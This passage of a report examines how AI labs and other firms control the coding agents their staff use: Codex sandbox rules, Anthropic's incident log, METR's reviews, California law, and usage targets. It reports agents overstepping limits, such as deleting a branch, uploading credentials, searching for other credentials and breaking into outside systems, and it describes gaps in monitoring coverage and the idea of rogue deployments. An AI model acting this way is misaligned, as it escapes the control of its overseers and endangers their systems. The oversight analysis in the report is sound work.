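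Staff at both companies also use AI on an unusual scale. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, a figure critics cite in a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. List prices are what a customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower.

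These figures don't show how many agents the companies run or what the agents can access. But an engineer who read every line of their own code in 2024 could not read 45 times as much now, so both companies need controls that work without a person watching each step.

### OpenAI's rules for Codex

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it governs its coding agent internally, in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company wants routine work to proceed without interruption and riskier actions to stop for review. It published extracts from its settings, which would treat an engineer's agent like this:

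| What Codex tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edit code in the engineer's usual development folder | It runs in the sandbox without approval |
| View a proposed code change, or read a running service's status and logs | It runs outside the sandbox without approval, because a rule lists the command as harmless |
| Search the web | It gets only copies that OpenAI has stored |
| Connect to OpenAI's own sites | The network proxy lets it through |
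| Connect to an unfamiliar site | It needs approval |
| Connect to Pastebin, a site where people share text publicly | The network proxy blocks it |
| Run a command that OpenAI has listed as dangerous | A rule blocks it or requires approval |

These rules distinguish throughout between reading a system and changing it. An agent investigating a broken service can read the service's logs freely, but the published rule doesn't let it restart or delete anything.

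Another model often approves an agent's actions. By the end of April, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed at OpenAI came from sessions using Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Those sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Long automated sessions process the most text, so Auto-review's share of the text doesn't mean that most employees use it.

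Staff can't override the requirements, one of which limits Codex to read-only access or editing within set folders. This rules out the full access that Altman gave Codex in January. The requirements cover the desktop app, the command line and the extension for code editors. But OpenAI tests different versions on different teams and user groups, so the published extract may not apply to every researcher.

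OpenAI also requires staff to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which keeps their activity in the company's compliance logs. The computer's secure credential store holds the login. Microsoft and IMDA recommend giving each agent a separate account with fewer rights, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this. If an agent acts under its engineer's account, OpenAI has to rely more on the sandbox and the command rules to limit it.

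Codex's logs can include the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the connections the proxy allowed or blocked. Ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, but the Codex logs can help explain why. When that software raises an alert about Codex, a second AI agent reads the logs and compares what the user asked for with what Codex did. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the agent behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake, or caused a problem that needs escalation.

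People therefore make the final decision, but a model selects and interprets much of the evidence for them. OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts the security team receives, how many are serious or how often the triage agent misjudges one. Logging prompts is more intrusive than Canale and Soulis's detector, which never records them. OpenAI also uses the logs to track how staff adopt Codex and where its network rules interrupt them.

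OpenAI has a separate system that monitors its internal agents for misaligned behaviour. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined it on site for three weeks from 21 July. They found gaps, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

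METR estimated that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models through one major interface was eligible for monitoring, meaning that OpenAI intended its monitor to read it. For Codex agents using that interface, the figure was 99.2%. The share the monitor actually read may have been lower. The estimates also leave out agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine. OpenAI was already expanding the system, so its coverage may now be better.

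OpenAI doesn't expect to keep the present limits forever. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that the company can trust with the same permissions as employees. In April they wrote, "We do not live in that future today", though a footnote suggested it might arrive as soon as late 2026. OpenAI hasn't said what evidence would justify giving agents those permissions.

### What Anthropic has published

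Anthropic has published fewer of the settings its staff work under, but more about what has gone wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May, such access was "routine", and Anthropic said it made developers more productive.

Anthropic divides the risk from agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that more capable agents can do more damage. Expected harm is roughly likelihood multiplied by damage, so if failures became ten times rarer while the damage from each grew a hundredfold, expected harm would be ten times higher. Anthropic hasn't published figures for either, so outsiders can't tell whether expected harm has risen or fallen.

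Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes the branch deletion described earlier. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. After a login error, one agent began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another tried to put a script on an outside code-sharing service so someone could help debug it.

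Anthropic calls these agents "overeager" because they were pursuing the user's goal but went further than the user would have allowed. In March, the company said it didn't see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. Several of these cases are failures of least privilege as well as judgement, since an agent can't upload a credential it has no access to.

Readers can't calculate an incident rate from the log because Anthropic hasn't published the number of entries or the amount of work they came from. The log also depends on someone noticing an incident. The 52 cases Anthropic used to test auto mode came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or the company flagged it afterwards.

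Anthropic's periodic risk reports describe its controls more systematically. The February report covers automatic monitoring of staff's Claude Code use, monitoring of pull requests, and the informal monitoring that comes from people using the models every day. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has sections on sandboxing and blocking classifiers for internal deployments, and on a review before a model enters internal use. That review resembles the admission rules other companies apply to agents, but it applies to the model.

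Claude models do much of the monitoring, after the agents have acted. They check all of one category of the agents' reasoning but only samples of other traffic, including 25% of the consequential tool requests from common coding agents. Sampling can reveal behavior that occurs hundreds of times, but it is less reliable for catching a single serious action, and preventing one requires a control that blocks it beforehand.

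Anthropic has disclosed failures of its own monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, the August report covers, among other subjects, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. He was pleased that the company had voluntarily revealed so much, though he found some of it alarming.

He was also unconvinced that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, citing three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in a later review. These were not ordinary staff agents, because they were running without their usual safeguards in an outside firm's test environment, but the incidents are still relevant to whether Anthropic notices when an agent leaves its intended environment.

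Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By the end of August, the company had changed its containment and monitoring and was planning an independent review with METR.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already examined Anthropic's claims several times. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They saw only the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and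 its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

The METR reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

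The reason for the low rating matters because capabilities change quickly. A company can run a model under poor monitoring if the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the same monitoring may be dangerous with the next model. Anthropic's argument has a similar weakness because it starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

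Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review. The August changes came before the review, as did a September promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

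The extra access didn't let the public see much more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

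METR's earlier assessments also differed in how much it had access to. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Assessment | What METR could see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
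| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February report | The unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low but not negligible, with weaknesses in several supporting claims |
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning, and private information on use and monitoring | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
| Anthropic, misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
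| Anthropic, automated research, November | The private report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission, unlike an unapproved agent, which an employee chose to start. METR judged whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one, and expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the months after March.

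METR has disclosed limits on its independence. In the four-company assessment, each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

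These objections are stronger against treating METR as a regulator than against using its findings as evidence. The October review plainly criticised Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic allowed its publication. But a company that can veto a review might block a harsher one, possibly without the public finding out.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published accounts of their staff's agents as detailed as OpenAI's description of Codex. Google and Meta gave METR their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so its public summary contains little about either company's rules.

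xAI is not on METR's list of participants. Companies could leave silently, so xAI may have declined, withdrawn or never been invited. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show what controls xAI puts on its staff's agents.

Most public information about Meta's internal agents comes from press reports of particular cases, such as the Sev 1 incident in March. Outsiders know how the agent failed in that incident, but not what rules it was supposed to follow.

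### What the law requires

The main American law on internal use is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Maheshwari and colleagues also name New York's RAISE Act. SB 53's most extensive requirements apply to large frontier developers, which train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its precautions before using a model extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

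By default, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers do not see them.

SB 53 sets no rules on sandboxes, approval prompts or separate accounts. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Most events like those in Anthropic's log would fall far below that threshold, so the act leaves everyday governance of agents to the company.

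Anthropic also writes the compliance framework it has to follow. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, criticised the framework for containing no binding provisions on internal deployments, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. Flexibility has some value when models change every few months, but a vague framework gives the state little to enforce.

In October, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on subjects including security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny. The requests don't establish that either company broke the law.

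## How rules spread between companies, and what works against them

The law leaves the everyday handling of agents to companies, so they have had to find rules elsewhere. In 2026 the main sources were executives who spoke publicly about restricting their own staff, security researchers, governments, and the default settings of the products companies bought.

The link between two organisations' rules is clearest where one's guidance cites the other's. Similar rules alone don't prove that one company copied another, since many firms were reacting to the same program in the same few weeks.

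### From executives, researchers and governments to other firms

The first warnings were internal and reached other companies when the executives talked about them. Jason Grad of Massive wrote to his staff on 26 January, and Valere banned OpenClaw after an employee brought it up on 29 January, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Valere's Guy Pistone announced his ban in a LinkedIn video, according to Villpress' *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*. In February, WIRED described the ban alongside the Meta executive's threat of dismissal.

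A warning like this spreads quickly because it is short and comes from someone in the same position as the reader, but it loses detail as it spreads. The widely reported "Meta ban", for example, came from one manager's order, and a company that copied the ban as reported would have adopted a stricter rule than that order.

Security researchers' findings spread more slowly but kept more of their detail. Koi Security counted malicious skills on 1 February, and Microsoft published advice on isolating OpenClaw on 19 February. IMDA cited both in its case study of 14 May, so vendors' findings took about three months to become part of a government's advice.

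Singapore's IMDA issued general guidance on agents before most companies had heard of OpenClaw. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is dated 19 January, a week before Grad's message. The case study applies the framework to OpenClaw under four headings: limit the risks in advance, make people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Companies can ignore this advice without penalty, but a security team can cite it when asking for money or time.

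The Information reported in March that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises had told staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. On 23 March, China released security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, which IMDA also lists among its references. Including cloud providers makes sense because Tencent Cloud and Alibaba Cloud were already offering one-click installation of OpenClaw. A change to a provider's installer alters the starting point for all its customers, while a staff warning reaches only one organisation.

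### Why a default can matter more than a policy

When Anthropic made auto mode the default setting for individual and Team plans on 14 August, people at many companies began working under a new approval rule that their employers had not written.

A written policy works only if staff know about it, understand it and bother to follow it. Suppose 1,000 employees install an agent whose sandbox is off by default, and company policy tells them to turn it on. If 400 do, 600 agents run without a sandbox. If the vendor instead ships the agent with the sandbox on and 100 employees turn it off, only 100 agents run without one, even if the company has no policy.

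Defaults matter most at small firms, which may have nobody to write a policy or check the settings. They can also undermine a policy. IMDA describes OpenClaw's default settings as permissive. OpenAI turned Dots on for Enterprise customers in November, so a firm that had decided against personal agents had to act to enforce that decision.

People turn off safe defaults that get in their way. Claude Code used to prompt for approval by default, yet in June a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that can't accept this has to lock the setting, which turns the default into a control. IMDA similarly wants the system to enforce approvals where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to wait for one.

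### Meta's change from warnings to its own agents

Meta tried to buy OpenClaw early in 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg was briefly obsessed with it, according to its creator, Peter Steinberger, as reported by Gizmodo. At the same time, one Meta executive was threatening to dismiss people over it. This suggests that Meta's leaders did not object to agents of this kind as long as Meta controlled them.

By March, Meta's staff were using in-house agents similar to OpenClaw, including one called MyClaw. That spring, a few Meta engineers told *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, that many developers were running such an agent at great expense and getting little from it.

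Meta also planned a version for the public. Mann's *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* reported in May that the company was training an agent inspired by OpenClaw and wanted to start internal tests by the end of June. Gizmodo reported that Meta had built closed imitations of sites such as Reddit, Etsy and DoorDash to train the agent in, so its early mistakes could not affect real shops or accounts.

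By early September, Meta employees had been able to use Hatch for several weeks. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that the company encouraged them to try it but did not require it. That same week, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was moving its staff chat to Slack because Slack was the strongest platform for agents. About half a year earlier, a Meta executive had kept an agent off his team's laptops.

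*Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of Meta's usage metrics, reports that some employees were reluctant to connect the Hatch agent to their private mail or calendars. Meta had earlier started and then stopped a programme that recorded keystrokes and other activity on work devices to train AI. In effect, these employees were practising least privilege to protect themselves from their employer, rather than to protect their employer from the agent.

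Meanwhile, Meta strictly limited how engineers in its applied AI engineering division could use two well-established outside agents, Claude Code and Codex, according to internal guidelines seen by The Information. Meta feared distillation, which means building a model from the outputs of a rival's model. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because the outside models' output might get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies."

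Meta made this rule because it was worried about where an agent's work would go afterwards, whereas most controls on agents limit what an agent can read or change. An engineer could run Claude Code safely, in a perfect sandbox with a separate account and an attentive reviewer, and still break the rule by putting the result into a training set. To enforce the rule, Meta would have to record which model produced each piece of code or text, and keep that record attached when people copy the material.

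### Other companies' versions

Nvidia announced NemoClaw in March at its GTC conference, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy. Axios described NemoClaw as a set of services that Nvidia said would make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. By August, NemoClaw had a serious flaw of its own.

The startup Genspark took a simpler approach and rented each user a virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud for $80 or $140 a month, according to The Information. If the agent downloads malware, the user can reset or destroy the computer. This limits harm to the computer but does not protect any mailbox the user has connected.

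Google's staff tested an agent called Remy inside an employees-only version of the Gemini app, according to New Claw Times' *Meta Building OpenClaw-Style Agent for 3 Billion Users, Targeting Q4 2026 Launch*. AI agents write that newsletter, so the details are uncertain.

Amazon's version, MeshClaw, is better documented. More than three dozen employees worked on it, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, and Amazon said the tool let thousands of staff automate repetitive tasks each day. It can start code deployments, sort email and act in Slack. NeuronFeed, a site that summarises press reports, quotes one employee as saying of it, "The default security posture terrifies me." Amazon built the agent itself, so it was responsible for those defaults.

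### What an in-house version fixes and what it leaves

An in-house or hardened version mainly solves the problems that come from strangers' software and from not knowing who is using it.

| Problem | Effect of an in-house version |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't know who runs the agent | It can see the users of its own agent, but staff may still run others |
| Strangers publish malicious skills | The company can offer only skills it has reviewed |
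| Company data goes to an outside model provider | This stops only if the company also runs the model |
| Hidden instructions in mail and web pages | The agent still reads text from strangers |
| Too much access | The company can set narrow permissions, but may also connect more systems |
| A person follows the agent's bad advice | No change |

Meta's Sev 1 incident illustrates the last row. According to *Internal AI agent causes security incident at Meta*, mikece's summary of reporting by The Verge, a spokesperson described the agent as similar to OpenClaw but running in a secure environment. That environment didn't protect the data, because the agent caused the exposure by giving wrong advice to an employee working outside it.

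An agent may well get more access when it becomes official. An employee who experiments with OpenClaw has to connect each account by hand and may hesitate over the important ones. An official agent can come with the accounts already connected, and employees don't feel they are taking a risk by using it. MeshClaw can deploy code, for example, which few companies would have let OpenClaw do in February. The in-house version probably fails less often, but its failures can do more damage.

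Meta and Google also had a commercial reason to give these agents to staff, because the staff were testing a future product. Testing on employees before customers is normal and sensible, but the people running the product may want as many testers and connected accounts as possible, while the security team wants few of either.

### The pressure to use AI

While they were restricting some agents, Amazon and Meta were also pressing staff to use more AI. Amazon wanted four in five of its developers to use it every week, according to TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets*. Staff could also compare how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, and "tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many as possible to look productive.

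Some Amazon employees gave MeshClaw unnecessary tasks to raise their scores. Employees, not management, created one ranking, KiroRank. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it was a test version used by only some staff, and shut it down on 29 May. The company said it measured tokens to understand costs and discouraged people from using them to judge developers' productivity. National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use* also cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Amazon discouraged managers from judging performance this way. Evidently, not all staff believed this. If a company publishes a target and colleagues can see each other's numbers, people may reasonably assume that the numbers affect how they are judged.

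Janelle Gale, Meta's head of personnel, announced in 2025 that the company would treat "AI-driven impact" as a core expectation of its staff from the following year. In January, Meta changed its reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more, according to Fortune (2026). It pushed AI use partly because many engineers weren't using the tools consistently. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* describes training and an internal game in which employees earned badges for AI milestones.

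An employee also built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 people at Meta and listed the top 250. Some staff left agents running for hours to climb it. The employee took it down in April after its data leaked.

In June, a memo to about 6,000 Meta employees warned that internal AI costs were running into the billions. According to Cornelißen, staff had used 73.7 trillion tokens in a little over 30 days. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so that is roughly 930 million tokens each. This is far more than anyone could read, and the most likely explanation is agents working in long loops.

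Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in a memo, "Nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them." Cornelißen dates the memo to June, but 龙 dates it to April in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Meta formally retreated at the start of September, when two senior executives told engineers in a memo that the company would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate their impact. They also wrote that 93% of code changes were made with an agent's help and that adoption was not itself the goal. Meta called the change a clarification and said it had always judged people on their contributions. Some employees told WIRED that the change was small but welcome, because they no longer felt they had to use AI where it didn't help.

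Amazon followed in late October with revised guidance that told engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The public reasons for both retreats were cost and the quality of work. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026), for example, mentions higher costs and complexity. Neither company is known to have cited security. The pressure to use AI could therefore return if tokens became much cheaper. Some of it remains at Meta, where employees still assume that managers want to see them using AI, and Hatch uses more tokens than earlier tools.

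Red Hat, a business software company, capped its developers' AI use at $300 per person per month, according to Cornelißen's summary of a report in The Register. A cap removes the reason to waste tokens, but a developer who reaches it before the month ends may finish the job with a personal subscription, which the company can't see.

### How a usage target can defeat a security rule

A company might rank staff by how many tokens they use while requiring agents to stay in a sandbox and stop for approval. Suppose two of its engineers use the same approved agent. The first follows the policy, so her agent often waits for an answer and does about two hours of work a day. The second turns the checks off and lets his agent run overnight, so it works ten hours a day. He uses about five times as many tokens and ranks higher. The ranking doesn't show his settings, so his manager sees only that he is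 doing better.

An employee who cares only about the review will break the rule if

*b* > *q* × *c*

where *b* is the benefit of the higher score, *q* is the chance that the company notices the violation, and *c* is the cost to the employee if it does. A company that counts tokens but never checks the settings has a positive *b* and a *q* close to zero. Raising the penalty then does little good. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, even a penalty 500 times as large as the benefit isn't enough.

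The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in a 1991 article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization*. When a job has several parts and the employer rewards only those it can measure, employees put less effort into the rest. The employer sometimes does better with no performance pay.

What the company counts also affects which rule weakens. Token counts usually cover only the company's own accounts, so they give staff no reason to use an unapproved agent and may draw them towards the approved one. Output targets don't favour the approved agent, because finished code counts whether or not that agent wrote it. The firm that doubled its pull requests had an output target, and human review became less common there.

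Even staff who break no rule can add risk by giving agents pointless tasks to inflate their own scores. If 5,000 employees each give an agent ten such tasks a week, and one task in 10,000 ends in a serious mistake, the company should expect about five serious mistakes a week.

A company can avoid the conflict by dropping the usage target or by locking the security settings so that employees can't loosen them to meet it. It can also measure both usage and security, for instance by counting only the work that an agent does inside its sandbox. However, Cornelißen notes that in Germany an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. This requirement applies fairly clearly to a ranking of individual employees by token use, and probably also to software that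 records who runs which agent.

There is little evidence that usage targets weakened security at Amazon or Meta. Amazon employees inflated their usage numbers, and several separately worried about MeshClaw's security, but no public report shows that anyone switched off a safeguard to reach a target. The Meta engineers who spoke to The Pragmatic Engineer blamed outages on overuse of AI, but they were only a few people, and an outage isn't necessarily a breach of policy.

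### Research on why employees break security rules

Researchers had studied ordinary security violations, such as sharing passwords, for years before these agents existed. In a 2011 survey in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, Ken Guo and colleagues examined employees who knowingly break security rules without meaning harm. Employees' intention to break a rule depended on whether doing so would help them do their job, how risky they thought it was, what their workgroup considered normal, and whether it fitted their self-image. The sanctions they expected had no significant effect.

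In a 2010 paper in *MIS Quarterly*, Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance found that employees' excuses, such as that nobody would get hurt or that the work had to get done, predicted their intention to break a rule. Once the researchers accounted for these excuses, formal sanctions no longer predicted it.

However, John D'Arcy and colleagues found in a 2009 paper in *Information Systems Research* that people who expected severe punishment were less inclined to misuse computer systems. The Meta executive's threat may therefore have worked on some of his team, especially since dismissal is about the most severe punishment a company can impose.

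The first two studies fit what employees have since said about AI. In Okta's survey, most workers who had used unapproved tools said that their own accounts were easier to use and that their team already considered the tool normal. A usage target would strengthen both influences, since it makes the shortcut more valuable and shows everyone how much their colleagues use AI. But this is an inference from older research, and no peer-reviewed study appears to have tested these explanations on staff who run AI agents.

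The older research is also limited because it mostly relies on what people say they would do, and people may not admit to breaking rules or may misjudge themselves. It also assumes that a person decides to commit the violation. With an agent, an employee may decide only to start a job, and the agent may then search for a credential that nobody told it to use. Theories about the employee's motives can help explain why the agent had so much access, but not why the agent used it.

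A large company could fairly easily test whether usage targets give staff a motive to turn off sandboxes or connect unapproved agents. It could remove the target for half its teams, chosen at random, and compare how often each half did these things. Several firms have dropped their targets, but for everyone at once, which makes the effect hard to separate from that of other changes.

### Restrict first, or supply a safe version

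Grad's motto is "mitigate first, investigate second." As with the first bans, this works best while a tool is new and staff don't yet depend on it, and it works only if the company then investigates.

Huang and the vendors of hardened agents want companies to supply a safe version quickly. If people break rules mainly because it helps them work, as Guo and colleagues' results suggest, a good approved tool removes much of the reason to break them. Gael Breton, a marketing entrepreneur, called Anthropic's Dispatch, which lets users start Cowork tasks from a phone, "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and guessed that it could do 90% of the same things far more securely. But an employee who wants OpenClaw for something in the other 10% will still have a reason to install it.

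A company that rushes to replace an unsafe agent may produce another unsafe one. The employee who feared MeshClaw's defaults evidently thought Amazon had done this. The vendors favour a solution that they sell.

Supporters of these two positions disagree mostly about how long staff will wait, and few companies know this about their own staff. A company whose employees would tolerate a two-month ban loses little by testing first. If half the employees would install the agent at home within a week, offering a rough but isolated version may be safer than a ban.

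### Treating agents as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed on 10 October that companies handle AI models the way they handle employees with powerful access. Nadella (2026) argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour back to its training data or weights, so a provider's assurances can't relieve a company of responsibility. He warns that anything capable enough, once it can reach important systems, may make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, though he doesn't assume that models are malicious.

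Companies already manage this risk with people by checking their identity, limiting their privileges and recording what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, and wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." The model may propose an action, but software outside the model decides whether it can happen. His seven principles ask a company to:

- avoid depending on one model for an important outcome, or letting a model check its own work;
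- keep a tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, in a form people can read;
- test the whole system continuously, including its failures and attacks on it;
- decide for itself what each model can access and do;
- have audits that don't rely on the model under review;
- assume that a model is compromised, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task;
- tell those affected when something goes wrong, and share the lessons with the industry.

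Most of this resembles what Microsoft's researchers and IMDA had recommended for OpenClaw. The main difference is that the February advice covered one immature program, which most companies could refuse to run, whereas Nadella applies the same suspicion indefinitely to every frontier model, including those in products that a company has approved and paid for.

Nine days later, Microsoft released tools built on the idea. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes how they work:

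1. Microsoft's software looks for agents on employees' machines. It can now recognise 60 types, 35 of them new.
2. Each agent gets its own identity, including unknown agents that the software discovers.
3. The agent receives only the permissions its current task needs, for as long as the task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for.
4. The software keeps a risk score for the agent, which rises if the agent's behaviour drifts from what the user or company intended.
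5. As the score rises, the agent may lose the ability to change anything, then need a person's approval for serious actions. At the top of the scale, the software isolates or stops it.

This could remove a mail assistant's write access within moments if it suddenly began copying thousands of messages, without anyone having to notice and get to the machine. If the score rises too easily, agents will keep stopping in the middle of legitimate work and people will look for other agents. If it rises too slowly, the assistant will keep its access while it does the damage.

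The tools also show how hard Nadella's principles are to follow. He warns against using one opaque model to watch another, which he calls "nested black boxes." Microsoft's release includes Guardian Agents, which investigate when an agent's score changes and can contain that agent on their own. People still set the policies and approval rules, and the monitoring runs outside the agent's sandbox, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. But in some cases, one AI system will still decide whether another can be trusted.

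The comparison between agents and employees is imperfect. An employee can fear dismissal or prosecution, and most have a conscience. Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer of the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies should treat AI like an employee who understands only rules and not morals. Different employees also make different mistakes, while a thousand agents running the same model may all follow the same hidden instruction at once. Access limits carry over well from people to agents, but punishment and loyalty don't, so a company has to rely more on access limits with agents than with staff.

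Capping an agent at its user's authority also does little to limit an executive's agent, which could still reach almost everything.

Nadella's proposal shows how these rules spread. Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that by late November Nadella was repeating it to an audience at Commonwealth Bank in Sydney, saying that every agent and model needed its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely, a business adviser, compared this to a bank's register of who may sign for what, and said most companies have no such register for AI. A bank that wants one can now buy much of it from Microsoft, so customers get the advice and the product together. If the product's defaults are strict, they may have more effect than the essay.
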